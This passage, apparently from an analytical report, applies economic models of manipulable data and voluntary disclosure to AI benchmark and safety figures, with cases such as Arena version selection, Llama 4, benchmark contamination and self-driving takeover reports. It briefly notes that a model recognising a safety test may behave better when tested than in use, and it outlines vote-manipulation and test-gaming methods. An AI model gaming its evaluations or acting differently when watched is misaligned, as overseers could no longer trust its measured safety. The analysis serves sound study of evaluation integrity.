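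A stronger correlation reduces bias, but it also makes publishing less valuable to a firm, so fewer firms commit to it, which offsets the reduction. The commitment covers only whether a firm will publish, and every firm that makes it still biases its report.

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies the decision-maker who uses the data, such as a bank that sets interest rates from credit scores. People in the model differ in the quality the bank cares about and in their gaming ability, and their cost of manipulation follows the same formula as the AI developers' above. The paper assumes that manipulation has no benefit, that the decision-maker cares about accuracy but not the cost of manipulation, and that decisions follow a straight-line rule, as the outsiders' estimates do here.

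They conclude that the decision-maker should commit to reacting less than the data seem to justify. In their main example, a decision-maker who always makes the best use of the data ends up with a reaction strength of 0.68. By their formula, committing to 0.59 instead would reduce the average squared error by about 9%. At 0.68 the decision-maker is already using the data as well as possible, so a slightly weaker reaction barely reduces accuracy, and it immediately discourages manipulation. The commitment is hard to keep, because once people manipulate less, the best reaction to the data rises to 0.74 and the decision-maker will be tempted to react more strongly.

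The same reasoning would lower the reaction to the safety figure from 0.5 to about 0.43. Outsiders' average squared error would fall from 2.00 to 1.89, and total waste from 0.545 to about 0.39. A regulator might do this by giving a test score a fixed, modest weight in its decisions, but competing customers could not, because each would lose by ignoring useful information. The advice to react less can also reverse if the decision-maker values gaming ability itself. A college may want students who study well for tests, and perhaps engineers who are good at tuning a system to a test are also good at making it safer.

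All these firms have decided or promised to publish. When publishing is optional, the cost of biasing a report can lead a firm to publish nothing. Einhorn and Ziv (2012) assumed that investors know a firm's motives and can therefore subtract its bias exactly. In their model, firms that publish still bias their reports, and they bias them more when their news is better. A firm whose news is not good enough publishes nothing to avoid this cost. In a similar model by Korn (2004), no firm publishes when bias becomes very cheap, and every firm publishes the truth when it becomes very expensive.

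*Voluntary disclosure, disclosure bias and real effects* (Beyer and Guttman, 2010) adds an investment to this choice. An owner knows what the firm's existing assets are worth and has a profitable new project, but must sell shares to pay for it. The owner can first publish a report on the assets, and can bias it at a cost. Investors recognize the bias and correct for it.

Owners of firms with low-value or high-value assets publish and invest. Owners in the middle may do neither, even though the project is profitable, because they would have to bias their reports the most. The owner of the least valuable firm has no reason to bias the report, since investors recognize the firm anyway. As asset value rises, the bias grows at first, then shrinks among the most valuable firms, because appearing slightly more valuable matters less to an owner who already gives up only a small part of the firm.

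Suppose a firm sells shares to raise $10 million for a project worth $11 million, and investors overestimate the firm's existing assets by $1 million. By Beyer and Guttman's formula, the owner gains about $590,000 from the mistake if the assets are worth $5 million, but only about $160,000 if they are worth $50 million.

In the safety example, manipulation reduces real effort because outsiders stop trusting the figure. In Beyer and Guttman's model, investors learn the truth from every report, but real investment still falls because the report costs more than the project would earn. This problem is worse for less profitable projects. A middling AI developer could face a similar problem if it needed a flattering safety figure to raise money on fair terms.

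### Two models of benchmark gaming

Two recent models address AI tests directly. Both concern capability scores or overall quality rather than safety specifically, but the developers' incentives are similar.

Godey and colleagues describe a game in which each developer chooses a contamination level *c* between 0 and 1, the extent to which it trains on benchmark data. Its payoff, with the letters changed to avoid clashes, is

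*a(c − c̄) − dc − P × p(c) − k*

Here *c̄* is the average level among the other developers, *a* is how much a higher score is worth, and *d* is the damage contamination does to the system's general ability. The chance of detection, *p(c)*, rises from 0 to 1, and *P* is the penalty. The fixed cost *k* applies only to developers that contaminate at all.

Other developers' choices affect how much a developer earns but not which level of contamination is best for it, so all developers choose the same level. If *a* is no larger than *d*, that level is zero. Otherwise, they contaminate until the extra risk of a penalty cancels the extra gain, provided that doing so also covers the fixed cost.

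In an invented example, *a* = 1, *d* = 0.4, *P* = 1, *k* = 0.05 and *p(c)* = *c²*. Every developer chooses a contamination level of 0.3, so nobody gains an advantage, and each is 0.26 worse off than if all had abstained. If the penalty doubles, the best positive level falls to 0.15, where the gain no longer covers the fixed cost, so nobody contaminates.

Godey and colleagues think *a* probably exceeds *d* today, because the field values a lead on well-known benchmarks more than the quality of the text a system writes, and nobody can identify mild contamination with great confidence. They decided not to remove test data from their own training text, partly because they would be comparing their results with those of developers that had not removed it from theirs.

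The assumption that scores rise in a straight line with contamination is too simple. A model deliberately trained on a mix that was 75% test data beat comparable open models only modestly. If the gains shrink as contamination rises, developers will stop at a lower level of contamination than the straight-line assumption predicts.

In the game, as in the version of the safety example where *g* is 4 for everyone, all developers manipulate equally, none gains, and the ranking stays correct. Godey and colleagues get this result by assuming that every developer has the same costs and risk of detection. If these differed, developers would contaminate by different amounts, and the scores would be harder to interpret. The game also leaves out spending on real improvement, so it cannot show whether manipulation displaces that spending.

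*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models a firm's payoff as its reward from the score, minus the joint cost of effort on genuine quality and on benchmark-specific optimization, minus what it spends on influencing the design of the test. The paper does not work out how the firm divides its effort between the two. Its formal result is that firms have more reason to push for tests that suit them when more depends on the score.

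The joint cost matters because the same engineers may do both kinds of work. In the safety example, manipulation and real effort had separate costs, so manipulation could reduce effort only by making outsiders trust the figure less. Suppose instead that manipulation and effort compete for staff, which adds a cost of *0.2 × e × m*. With *g* at 4 for everyone, the reaction strength stays at 0.8, so outsiders trust the figure as much as before, but real effort falls from 0.8 to about 0.19. Manipulation hardly changes, at about 3.0.

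Esposito and Zhang also describe how gaming damages the score itself. For a given level of quality, the variance of the score is

*variance of systematic bias + (variance of noise) / B²*

where *B* is the test's validity. The first term agrees with the safety example, since a bias that is the same for everyone has no variance and does no harm. The second term adds a problem that the example lacks. Validity falls as developers learn what is in the test, and a question that is half exposed distinguishes between systems half as well. If every question were half exposed, validity would halve and the noise variance would rise from 1 to 4. The reaction strength would then fall to 0.5 even if every developer had the same *g*.

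In both of these models, developers settle, or could settle, at some level of effort. Competition for rank may be less stable. Chen and colleagues assume that developers know each other's hidden quality and are rewarded for their position on a leaderboard. If the effort needed to pass the next competitor is worth less than the higher place, no set of fixed choices is stable, because someone always gains by changing their effort. Passing can take very little effort. In their fitted results for five sizes of one AI model on a language test, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking. If the organizers first trained every version for 3,000 steps on the same data, the number of extra steps needed rose to 384,668.

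That method, which Chen and colleagues call tune-before-test, reduces *g* for everyone. It suits capability tests better than safety tests, because a safety figure should describe the system the public uses, and extra training would change how that system behaves.

### What the models assume about detection

Neither Esposito and Zhang nor Chen and colleagues include the chance that a developer is caught manipulating. The safety example also leaves it out, but there the expected penalty can be added to the cost of manipulation. Suppose a developer that adds *m* points is caught with probability *m²/80* and then loses 10. The expected penalty is *m²/8*, which equals the existing cost of manipulation when *g* is 4. Adding it doubles that cost, which has the same effect as halving *g* to 2. Manipulation falls from 3.2 points to 1.6, although the chance of being caught is then only about 3%.

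The benefit depends on detecting manipulation equally easily at every developer. Outsiders can examine a publicly downloadable AI system much more closely than one kept on the developer's own servers. If detection worked on only half of the developers, *g* would be 2 for that half and 4 for the rest. Average manipulation would fall, but outsiders who could not tell the two groups apart would find the published figure harder to interpret. The reaction strength would drop from 0.8 to 0.72, and the remaining uncertainty would rise from 0.8 to 1.1.

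## How published AI figures have been manipulated

The best-documented cases of manipulation in AI concern capability or popularity, which outsiders can check by asking a public model their own questions. Developers could use the same methods on safety figures: choosing among several results, choosing what counts as a failure, or fitting a model to the test. The main safety case here involves companies testing self-driving cars in California, which had to report how often a driver took over but largely decided for themselves which takeovers to count.

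### Choosing among results

Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks chatbots by popular vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their match-ups. Voters judge how useful and pleasant an answer is, so the ranking reflects capability and style far more than safety.

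Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, showed that developers could test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena under code names and publish only the best one. To find the hidden versions, they collected about 5,800 match-ups between January and March 2025, including the models' answers about who had made them. They traced 27 versions to Meta, all tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten to Google. Meta tested another 16 on a separate ranking for models that read images.

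Testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score inflates the result even if the versions are equally good, because each score depends partly on luck. If ten equally good versions get independent scores that follow a bell curve around their true level, the highest will be 1.54 standard deviations above that level on average.

If opponents are evenly matched, luck gives a model's Arena score a standard deviation of roughly 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. That is about 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum for a listing, and about 6 after 3,000.

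| Equally good versions tested | Best score above true level (standard deviations) | In points, 1,000 votes each | In points, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI developer Cohere, tried this on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the organizers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. With a standard deviation of 11, two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average, so chance can easily produce a gap of 17. The team then submitted two different versions of a larger model that had both done well in Cohere's own tests. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

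In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena accepted that choosing the best of many versions inflates a score, but estimated the effect at only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. It also pointed out that the larger effects in *The Leaderboard Illusion* came from a simulation in which the researchers chose the spread of scores themselves. The paper puts the simulated effect at about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another, and one spread of scores could not produce both.

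LMArena's other defence was that pre-release testing benefits everyone by helping developers find their best model. This is partly right. Suppose luck and real differences in quality each make the versions' scores vary with a standard deviation of 11 points. The highest-scoring of ten versions would then score about 24 points above the average. About 12 of those points would reflect better quality, at least as Arena's voters judge it, and the rest would be luck. Fresh votes remove the luck, though slowly if the site keeps the old votes. A lucky 17 points after 1,000 votes would shrink to about 6 after another 2,000.

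The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Singh and colleagues described an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies, and found no private versions from academic laboratories. LMArena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since Cohere competes on the ranking and LMArena (2026) reported that it sells evaluations to AI developers and works with OpenAI, Google and xAI.

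The same arithmetic applies to safety scores. Suppose a developer runs a 264-prompt test on ten versions of a model, each of which answers 11% of harmful requests. Each result would have a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points from chance alone, so the best of the ten would show a rate of about 8%. In practice the effect would probably be smaller, because similar versions tend to fail on the same prompts.

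### The Llama 4 episode

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it announced that "an experimental chat version" of its Maverick model had scored 1417 on LMArena, which put Meta in second place. Meta released a different version for download. That version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

Users had noticed that Maverick did much worse outside LMArena than its ranking suggested. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of its match-ups, in which the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. When LMArena adjusted for length and formatting, that version fell from second to fifth. Style therefore explains some of its lead over the released version, which ranked 32nd, but most of the gap came from other differences or from many models having similar scores. The Decoder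 cautioned that the scores of neighbouring models often differed only marginally, and that an older model ranked above some widely used ones from Anthropic.

In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to please voters, and promised to update its own policies. LMArena had not specifically forbidden customized versions, as Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out, and Meta had included the word "Experimental" in the model's name. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test questions, and blamed the models' uneven quality on services that were still setting them up.

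Yann LeCun, who was leaving as Meta's chief AI scientist, made the strongest statement against the company. He told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun had also said that he had almost no involvement in Meta's language models after the first Llama, so his account may be second-hand.

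These examples concern capability and style, but a developer could manipulate a safety figure in the same way by testing a more cautious version of its model than the one it sells.

### What Arena allows in 2026

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), as it stood on April 30, closes the loophole that Meta used. A developer that wants a score published before a model's full release must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. If the public version differs, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it retests the model.

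The rules still let a company test several versions privately, see the scores and withdraw any version it likes. Arena publishes nothing about unreleased versions, so a reader who sees a score of 1,400 cannot tell whether it is the only result or the best of thirty. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap the number of private versions, for example at three at a time, but Arena has done neither.

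LMArena marks a score as preliminary if the votes came in before the model's release, until it has collected enough new ones. It originally promised this label only for developers that tested more than ten versions at once. Its 2026 rules apply the label to any model tested anonymously before release, but do not specify how many new votes are enough.

Outsiders can also interfere with the votes. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated several ways to do this, using 100,000 past votes on 55 models. In the simplest, a developer's helpers vote for its model whenever they recognize it, and for the worse model when they see two others. Voting for the worse model helps because Arena calculates every score from all the results, so a rival's score falls when it loses to a weak model. With at most 10,000 added votes, this method raised models by up to 15 places.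 A slower method, which recalculates the scores to find the most helpful vote each time, raised them by up to 20. A rise of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes.

People helping a developer raise its model's rank do not need to recognize the models if they choose the right prompts. For example, if the developer's model is unusually good in Amharic, they can write only in Amharic and vote honestly for the better answer. A developer can also enter extra copies of a second model that loses to its main model but beats its rivals' models. In a simulation by Fleisig and colleagues, this typically raised the main model's rank by one to seven places. Together, the methods moved a model by up to 45 places. The study tested what the scoring method allows and did not catch any company manipulating it. The simulation also could not show how many of the false votes the site would notice and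 remove.

### Choosing what counts

Changing what counts as a failure can change a score substantially. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, had been marking some correct multiple-choice answers from Llama 4 as wrong because the model wrote "The best answer is A". The Decoder reported that accepting this wording raised the overall score of Llama 4 Scout from 36 to 43 and Maverick's from 49 to 50. The tester was correcting a mistake and announced the change, but the scores rose without any change to the models. xAI's change to the grading of its dishonesty test works the same way and affects a safety figure.

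California's reports on self-driving cars show what happens when companies make these choices. From 2014, the state required companies testing these cars on public roads to report each year how many miles the cars had driven and how often the technology had disengaged, either because it handed control to the driver or because the driver took over. Journalists then ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

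The rule counted a takeover if the technology had failed, or if safe driving required the test driver to take control at once. It did not count routine takeovers, such as those at the end of a test. Each company had to judge which takeovers were necessary for safety. In its first report, covering late 2014 to late 2015, Google said its cars left self-driving mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. It reported 341 takeovers in about 424,000 miles, or one every 1,240 miles. Google's drivers initiated 69 of these for safety reasons. The company replayed those 69 in a simulator and concluded that the car would have hit something in 13.

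Apple's 2018 report on its self-driving cars shows how much the takeover rate depends on which takeovers are counted. Until the middle of that year, Apple counted every takeover and recorded about 76,500 in 24,600 miles, or one every third of a mile. From July it counted only "important" ones, which might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation, and reported 28 in about 56,000 miles. That was one every 2,000 miles, a more than 6,000-fold improvement in the reported rate. Apple disclosed the change, so a careful reader could allow for it, but anyone comparing Apple with another company also needed to know which definition that company used.

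Small numbers also made the rankings less reliable. In the reports for 2019, the Chinese company Baidu came first with one takeover every 18,050 miles, up from about one every 206 miles the year before. Waymo, the former Google project, reported one every 13,200. But Baidu had only six takeovers in about 108,000 miles, while Waymo had 110 in 1.45 million. A count that small can vary a lot by luck alone, so Baidu's true rate could have been anywhere from one every 8,300 miles to one every 49,000. The companies had also driven on different roads, and a car needs less help in an empty suburb than in central San Francisco.

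Waymo argued in 2020 that takeover figures gave no relevant insight into its technology and did not distinguish it from competitors. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of its rival Cruise, called it a myth that takeovers show whether a car is ready for commercial use. Both companies had a commercial reason to play down a ranking they did not lead, but their criticism is sound. The measure could make testing more dangerous, because a test driver who waits a little longer before grabbing the wheel improves the company's score.

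In April 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing the annual count with reports of specific events, including system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck on the road. Operators would find it harder to exclude these events by redefining them, since a stuck car blocks traffic however its operator classifies it.

### Crash comparisons

Waymo now carries passengers in driverless cars, and its main published safety figure is its crash rate. In its 2026 analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, Waymo found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, Fortune reported in November.

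Waymo has less freedom in counting crashes than companies had in counting takeovers. US regulators publish the crash reports that operators of driverless cars must file, so outsiders can check Waymo's count against them. The remaining choices are mostly about how to estimate the human crash rate. US regulators have estimated that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, and correcting for this multiplies the human crash rate by 1/0.68, or 1.47. If the 82% reduction includes the correction, leaving it out would give 74%, which is a substantial change but not enough to reverse the conclusion.

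Waymo chooses the comparison and calculates the result. Independent experts have reviewed some earlier versions for a scientific journal, and the insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo's staff on a study comparing liability claims against Waymo with those against human drivers. Neither the review nor the study is an outside audit of each new figure. Still, a false claim would be riskier here than in the takeover reports, because injured people, police officers and insurers all have their own records of a crash.

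### Fitting the test

Developers can also train a model on material that resembles the test. Companies whose models appear on Arena see the requests that visitors send to those models, and companies with more models see more requests. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data.

To measure the value of Arena data, researchers trained versions of a model on the same total amount of material, with different shares from Arena. They tested the versions on ArenaHard, a set of questions drawn from the site. The model's win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. It improved little on other tasks, which suggests that it had mostly learned to suit Arena.

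LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and that an AI model judges the answers, so the result might not carry over to human voters. Singh and colleagues in effect replied by citing a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard scores and scores from human votes. However, that correlation comes from models that were not trained for this experiment, and tuning a model to one test can make its score a worse predictor of its score on the other.

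Contamination is more direct, because a model trained on a test's questions may remember the answers instead of working them out. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes how this risk arose with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for the problems, but the two organizations did not make this public until OpenAI advertised its o3 model's results on them in December 2024. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. This does not show that OpenAI broke the agreement, but it does mean that readers had to trust a promise they had not known about.

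The evidence of contamination is stronger for SWE-bench, in which models fix real bugs in open-source software. The original fixes are public, so they easily end up in training data. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on a popular version of the test after finding that every leading model it checked could reproduce some of the original fixes, or details of the problem descriptions, from memory. This shows that the models had seen part of the test, but not how much it raised their scores. The gain may be small, since the model that Godey and colleagues deliberately trained on test data did only modestly better than comparable ones.

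Branford and Kraft also mention a suspicion that developers choose training examples that closely resemble SWE-bench tasks, which would have a similar effect to memorizing them. They think widespread deliberate misconduct would be hard, if not impossible, to prove.

These examples all concern capability. A developer could train a model on a published safety test just as easily, and a model that recognizes a safety test may behave better during the test than in ordinary use.

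### A simulated market for AI tests

It is hard to study how these practices spread because outsiders cannot see how developers divide their budgets or how good their models really are. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which both are known. Six developers, a tester, a regulator, the media, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers interact over 40 rounds, each representing about a month.

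Every developer has a hidden skill level in each of six areas: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and working independently as an agent. Each of 13 tests rewards its own mix of these skills. Developers divide their money among research, safety and the product, and gradually infer from their scores what each test rewards. Language models made the decisions for developers, funders and the regulator in some runs, and fixed rules made them in others.

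Customers choose models partly by their published scores, but their satisfaction depends on the models' actual skills. The main result is the gap between a model's test score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match that test. A large gap means customers get less than they would expect from the score.

Some distortion is built into the scoring. Each published score is the developer's highest ever on that test, so lucky results inflate it. Reasoning and coding also count for more in the tests than they do for customers, and late in a run safety counts for less. A developer that follows its scores will therefore neglect things its customers need.

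When Dave and colleagues replaced public tests with secret ones, the gap shrank on ten of the 13 tests and grew on the other three, which covered following instructions, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap grew on the same three tests in all ten runs in which language models made the decisions.

This happens because the secret tests weight skills slightly differently from the public ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a public medical test weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35%. A model that scores 50 on knowledge and 70 on reasoning gets 57. If the secret version weights the two equally, the same model gets 60, although it is no better at medicine and its customers are no more satisfied. A model that is stronger in knowledge would score lower on the secret test, which might bring its score closer to what customers experience. When Dave and colleagues kept the weights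 the same and changed only what the tester published, the gaps grew in 40–70% of runs, much as they would by chance.

The result has more to do with scoring than with incentives. In the runs with fixed rules, Dave and colleagues found that 93–96% of the change came from scoring the same skills differently, rather than from developers investing differently. The instructions also didn't tell developers to target the secret tests, so the simulation provides little evidence on whether secrecy discourages deliberate manipulation.

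The details also depend on the researchers' choices. When the market started with a test of specialist knowledge, the gaps for clinical and legal reasoning never grew in the runs with fixed rules. When Dave and colleagues measured satisfaction only among customers who care most about safety, the direction of change reversed for four of the 13 tests. They describe the simulation as a source of hypotheses and do not use it to predict real markets. It leaves out the internal tests that developers use to decide whether a model is safe to release, so it represents public rankings better than the safety results in a system card.

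## Whether a reporting rule fixed in advance reduces overinvestment

Much of the manipulation described so far depended on choices companies made after seeing some of their results. Meta could pick among 27 versions of a model, and Apple changed its definition of a takeover halfway through a year. A reporting rule fixed in advance removes such choices.

Whether a reporting rule fixed in advance also reduces overinvestment depends on what the rule covers. In the numerical example, a rule that fixes the test method stops manipulation and cuts total waste by two-thirds. But outsiders then trust the figure more, so developers work harder to improve it and overinvestment rises. A rule that requires a coarser figure lowers both manipulation and overinvestment, but users learn less about safety and developers have a strong motive to break the rule.

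### What the rule commits a developer to

A reporting rule fixed in advance commits a developer, before anyone knows the results, to using a particular method and publishing the outcome however bad it is. For a jailbreak test, the rule might name the model version, the grader, the definition of an unsafe answer, the number of prompts and who will write them.

Companies and governments also make other commitments about safety figures, which leave the developer more room.

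| Commitment | Example | What the company can still decide after seeing results |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish | California's yearly reports on self-driving cars | Which takeovers to count |
| Promised target | xAI's limit of 50% on the MASK dishonesty test | How to grade the answers |
| Promised action | OpenAI's safeguards for models at its "Critical" level | Whether the evidence amounts to "Critical" |
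| Reporting rule fixed in advance | The jailbreak rule above | What to do about the figure, but not the figure itself |

Lassak (2020), in *Voluntary Disclosure, Price Informativeness, and Efficient Investment*, points out that economics researchers use "voluntary disclosure" both for publishing decisions that managers make after seeing their information and for policies they choose beforehand. The two can have opposite effects. Here, *discretionary disclosure* means deciding whether to publish a result after seeing it.

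### Why outsiders read silence as bad news

Discretion over what to report might seem harmless if outsiders draw the right conclusion from silence. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out this reasoning in 1981. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) note in *Bayesian Persuasion* that in both models the informed side cannot lie but can withhold information.

Suppose equal numbers of developers have safety scores of 60, 70, 80 and 90, and outsiders can check any score that a developer publishes. If nobody published, outsiders would assume 75 for everyone, so developers with 80 or 90 would publish. Outsiders would then assume an average of 65 for the rest, so developers with 70 would publish too. Only those with 60 would have nothing to gain from publishing, and outsiders would infer their score from their silence. Outsiders would therefore learn every score without a reporting rule.

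The argument fails if some developers have no score to publish. Ronald Dye introduced this complication in 1985, and many later models use it. Suppose four-fifths of developers have run a test, true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and outsiders cannot tell who has run it. A developer with a bad result can pass for one that never tested. Outsiders estimate a silent developer's score at about 31, the average across those that never tested (whose mean is 50) and those hiding low scores (whose mean is about 15). Anyone with a result below 31 stays silent. If only half of developers had run the test, the cut-off would be about 41.

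AI developers are in this position for most tests. Outsiders do not know which tests a company ran privately, and a new test may not be in use long enough for them to infer anything from an unreported result.

People may also be too trusting when information is withheld. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) cites laboratory experiments in which participants who received no information were not suspicious enough, so the people holding the information revealed less. The Los Angeles diners who did not penalize restaurants without a voluntary grade card made the same mistake.

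Developers can report selectively by staying silent, but also by exaggerating danger to slow their rivals down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* studies two competing laboratories that privately detect warning signs and choose what to share. When a laboratory can select evidence that makes a warning look more severe, its rival has reason to distrust even a real warning, unless the rival is close to being able to verify it. A rule that covered alarming results as well as reassuring ones would make real warnings more believable.

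### How the option to withhold raises investment

The developers in the Dye example have a reason to test other than learning about safety. An untested developer gets an estimate of 31. A developer that tests can publish any result above 31 and hide the rest, so its estimate averages about 55. Testing therefore raises its reputation by about 24 points on average without changing its system.

If every developer must publish whatever it finds, outsiders know that a developer that publishes nothing has not tested, so they assume 50 for it. Developers that test also average 50, so the reputational reward for testing disappears.

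Guttman and Meng (2021), in *The Effect of Voluntary Disclosure on Investment Inefficiency*, build this reward into a model of a manager who chooses a project, may learn how productive it is, and then decides how much to invest in it. In the model, managers who care about the short-term share price spend too much on learning how productive the project is, because those who get bad news can withhold it and pass for managers who learned nothing.

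Developers may also choose riskier projects. Suppose two ways of training a model both have an average safety score of 50, but one always scores between 40 and 60 and the other can score anywhere from 0 to 100. If outsiders assume a score of 31 when a developer publishes nothing, their average estimate is 50 for the reliable method and about 55 for the erratic one, because the developer can hide the worst scores. In Guttman and Meng's model, the riskier project also earns less on average, since a manager who hasn't learned its productivity is more likely to invest the wrong amount. A manager who could commit to full disclosure would always choose the less risky project.

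Whether overinvestment counts against letting AI developers choose what to report depends on what they overinvest in. Erratic training methods are bad to encourage, but extra testing may be good, because a developer that tests for the sake of its reputation can still discover a danger and fix it. A rule that forced developers to publish every result, without also requiring certain tests, could lead them to test less and so know less about their own models.

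Correcting a flawed test raises a similar problem. In *A Theory of Covenant Accounting Adjustment* (Gao, Jiang and Lu, 2026), a loan contract gives the lender control of a company if an accounting report is bad. Standard accounting rules can raise a false alarm about a healthy company or make a troubled one look healthy. The manager can search for these errors, and the lender can easily check any the manager reports. Managers always report false alarms, but they report flattering errors only when these are small. Because they can hide larger ones, they search more than is worthwhile for society. Committing to the standard rules is therefore sometimes better, even if they are known to be flawed.

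An AI developer that is allowed to correct its grader after seeing the score has the same incentives. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are unsafe. The grader misses 30 of those and wrongly flags 30 harmless ones, so the reported rate of 10% happens to be right. If the developer corrects only the false alarms, the reported rate falls to 7%. Each correction is justified, but together they make the rate less accurate. xAI's decision to stop counting role-play as lying also removed false alarms, and nobody outside the company knows how hard it looked for lies that the grader had missed.

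A manager who decides case by case whether to publish news can make share prices less informative on average, even without wishing to mislead anyone. In Lassak's model, the manager cares only about long-term profit and publishes news when it will prompt investors to do their own research, because the manager can learn from the resulting share price. Investors come to treat silence as a sign that little is uncertain, so they do less research when the manager publishes nothing.

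### What a developer gains by committing itself

A developer that writes its own reporting rule can choose one that suits its interests. Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example is a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The law requires the prosecutor to report the full outcome of an investigation, but the prosecutor decides how to investigate. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

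A perfect investigation would produce 30 convictions. The prosecutor gets more convictions from one that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and three in seven of the innocent, which is another 30 people. The judge knows how the investigation works, and so knows that an incriminated defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and convicts all 60.

A developer could do the same with a safety test. Suppose 30% of models are safe, and customers buy if a model is at least 50% likely to be safe. If the developer commits to a test that passes every safe model and three in seven unsafe ones, it will sell twice as often as with a perfect test. It does this without lying, hiding a result or changing the method. The commitment prevents manipulation after the fact, but the test is still poor because the developer designed it.

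So commitment can reduce what outsiders learn. Fréchette and colleagues tested this idea in a game where a sender tried to persuade a receiver to take a particular action. The sender first announced a plan for what to say in each situation, then learned the true situation and could revise the plan. The researchers varied the chance that the original plan would apply anyway. The higher that chance, the stronger the commitment.

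When senders could say anything, stronger commitment led them to convey more information, as the theory predicts, because receivers had little reason to believe a sender who could change the plan. When senders could hide the truth but not misstate it, stronger commitment led them to convey less. Without commitment, receivers treat silence as a bad sign, so most of the truth comes out. A committed sender can instead do as the prosecutor does and plan in advance to reveal only part of the truth.

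The effects were smaller than the theory predicts. With full commitment, receivers should have learned the same amount under both sets of rules, but they learned more when senders could not misstate the truth. Some senders seemed not to understand what commitment allowed them to do. Companies with lawyers and economists might exploit commitment better than the participants did.

Outsiders can check only some safety figures. A tester can rerun a harmful-answer test on a public model, but cannot check a claim about an unreleased version or about the company's internal monitoring. Reporting rules fixed in advance should help most with the claims that outsiders cannot check.

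### Extra tests in private

Unlike the prosecutor, who cannot investigate again in secret, an AI developer can privately retest a model at little expense. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who publicly commits to one test and publishes the result, but can then run more tests privately and publish only the results it likes.

To put their example in prices, suppose a customer pays nothing if the chance that a model is safe is below one-third, $2 million if it is between one-third and two-thirds, and $3 million if it is higher. The committed test leaves the chance at one-half, so the customer would pay $2 million. The developer then privately runs a second test that shows for certain whether the model is safe. If it is, the developer publishes the result and gets $3 million. If not, the developer withholds the result and hopes to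 keep the $2 million.

Customers can foresee this. If they know that some developers run extra tests, they may suspect a developer that publishes only the committed result of hiding something, and the result loses some of its value. Dai and colleagues show that the developer cannot get the full benefit of committing if outsiders are sufficiently unsure how many extra tests it can run and its preferred test sometimes leads to a result that it could improve on by publishing selectively.

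If either condition fails, the commitment can work. When outsiders know that the developer can run exactly three more tests, it can prove that it has hidden nothing by running three meaningless ones and publishing them all. When the reward is all or nothing, as with the judge's verdict, a developer that has passed cannot gain from another test, and one whose test showed the model to be unsafe has no better result to reveal. A reporting rule may therefore work better with a release threshold than in a market where every improvement raises the price.

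Outsiders do not necessarily lose when the developer does. If they think the developer could have run any number of hidden tests, there is an equilibrium in which they assume the worst about anything the developer has not proved, and the developer responds by choosing a fully revealing test at the start. There may also be other equilibria in which outsiders learn less. To be safe, a reporting rule should cover every test the developer might later want to publish, including those it runs after the one it committed to.

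### Two rules in the numerical example

In the earlier example, some developers found manipulation much easier than others. Without a rule, the reaction strength *b* was 0.5 and total waste was 0.545, most of it from manipulation.

Under **Rule A**, the developer commits to a fixed test method, which covers the model version, the source of the prompts, the grader and the publication of every run. An outsider enforces the commitment well enough to end manipulation. The figure again consists of safety, ordinary effort and luck, so *b* returns to 0.8.

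**Rule B** fixes a coarser figure. Developers may still manipulate, but they publish only a blurred result, for example from a short test, with a noise variance of 11.25 instead of 1. The reaction strength now satisfies

*b × (4 + 11.25 + 12b²) = 4*

which gives *b* = 0.25. Developers make half as much effort as they would without a rule, and manipulation costs a quarter as much, because its cost depends on *b²*.

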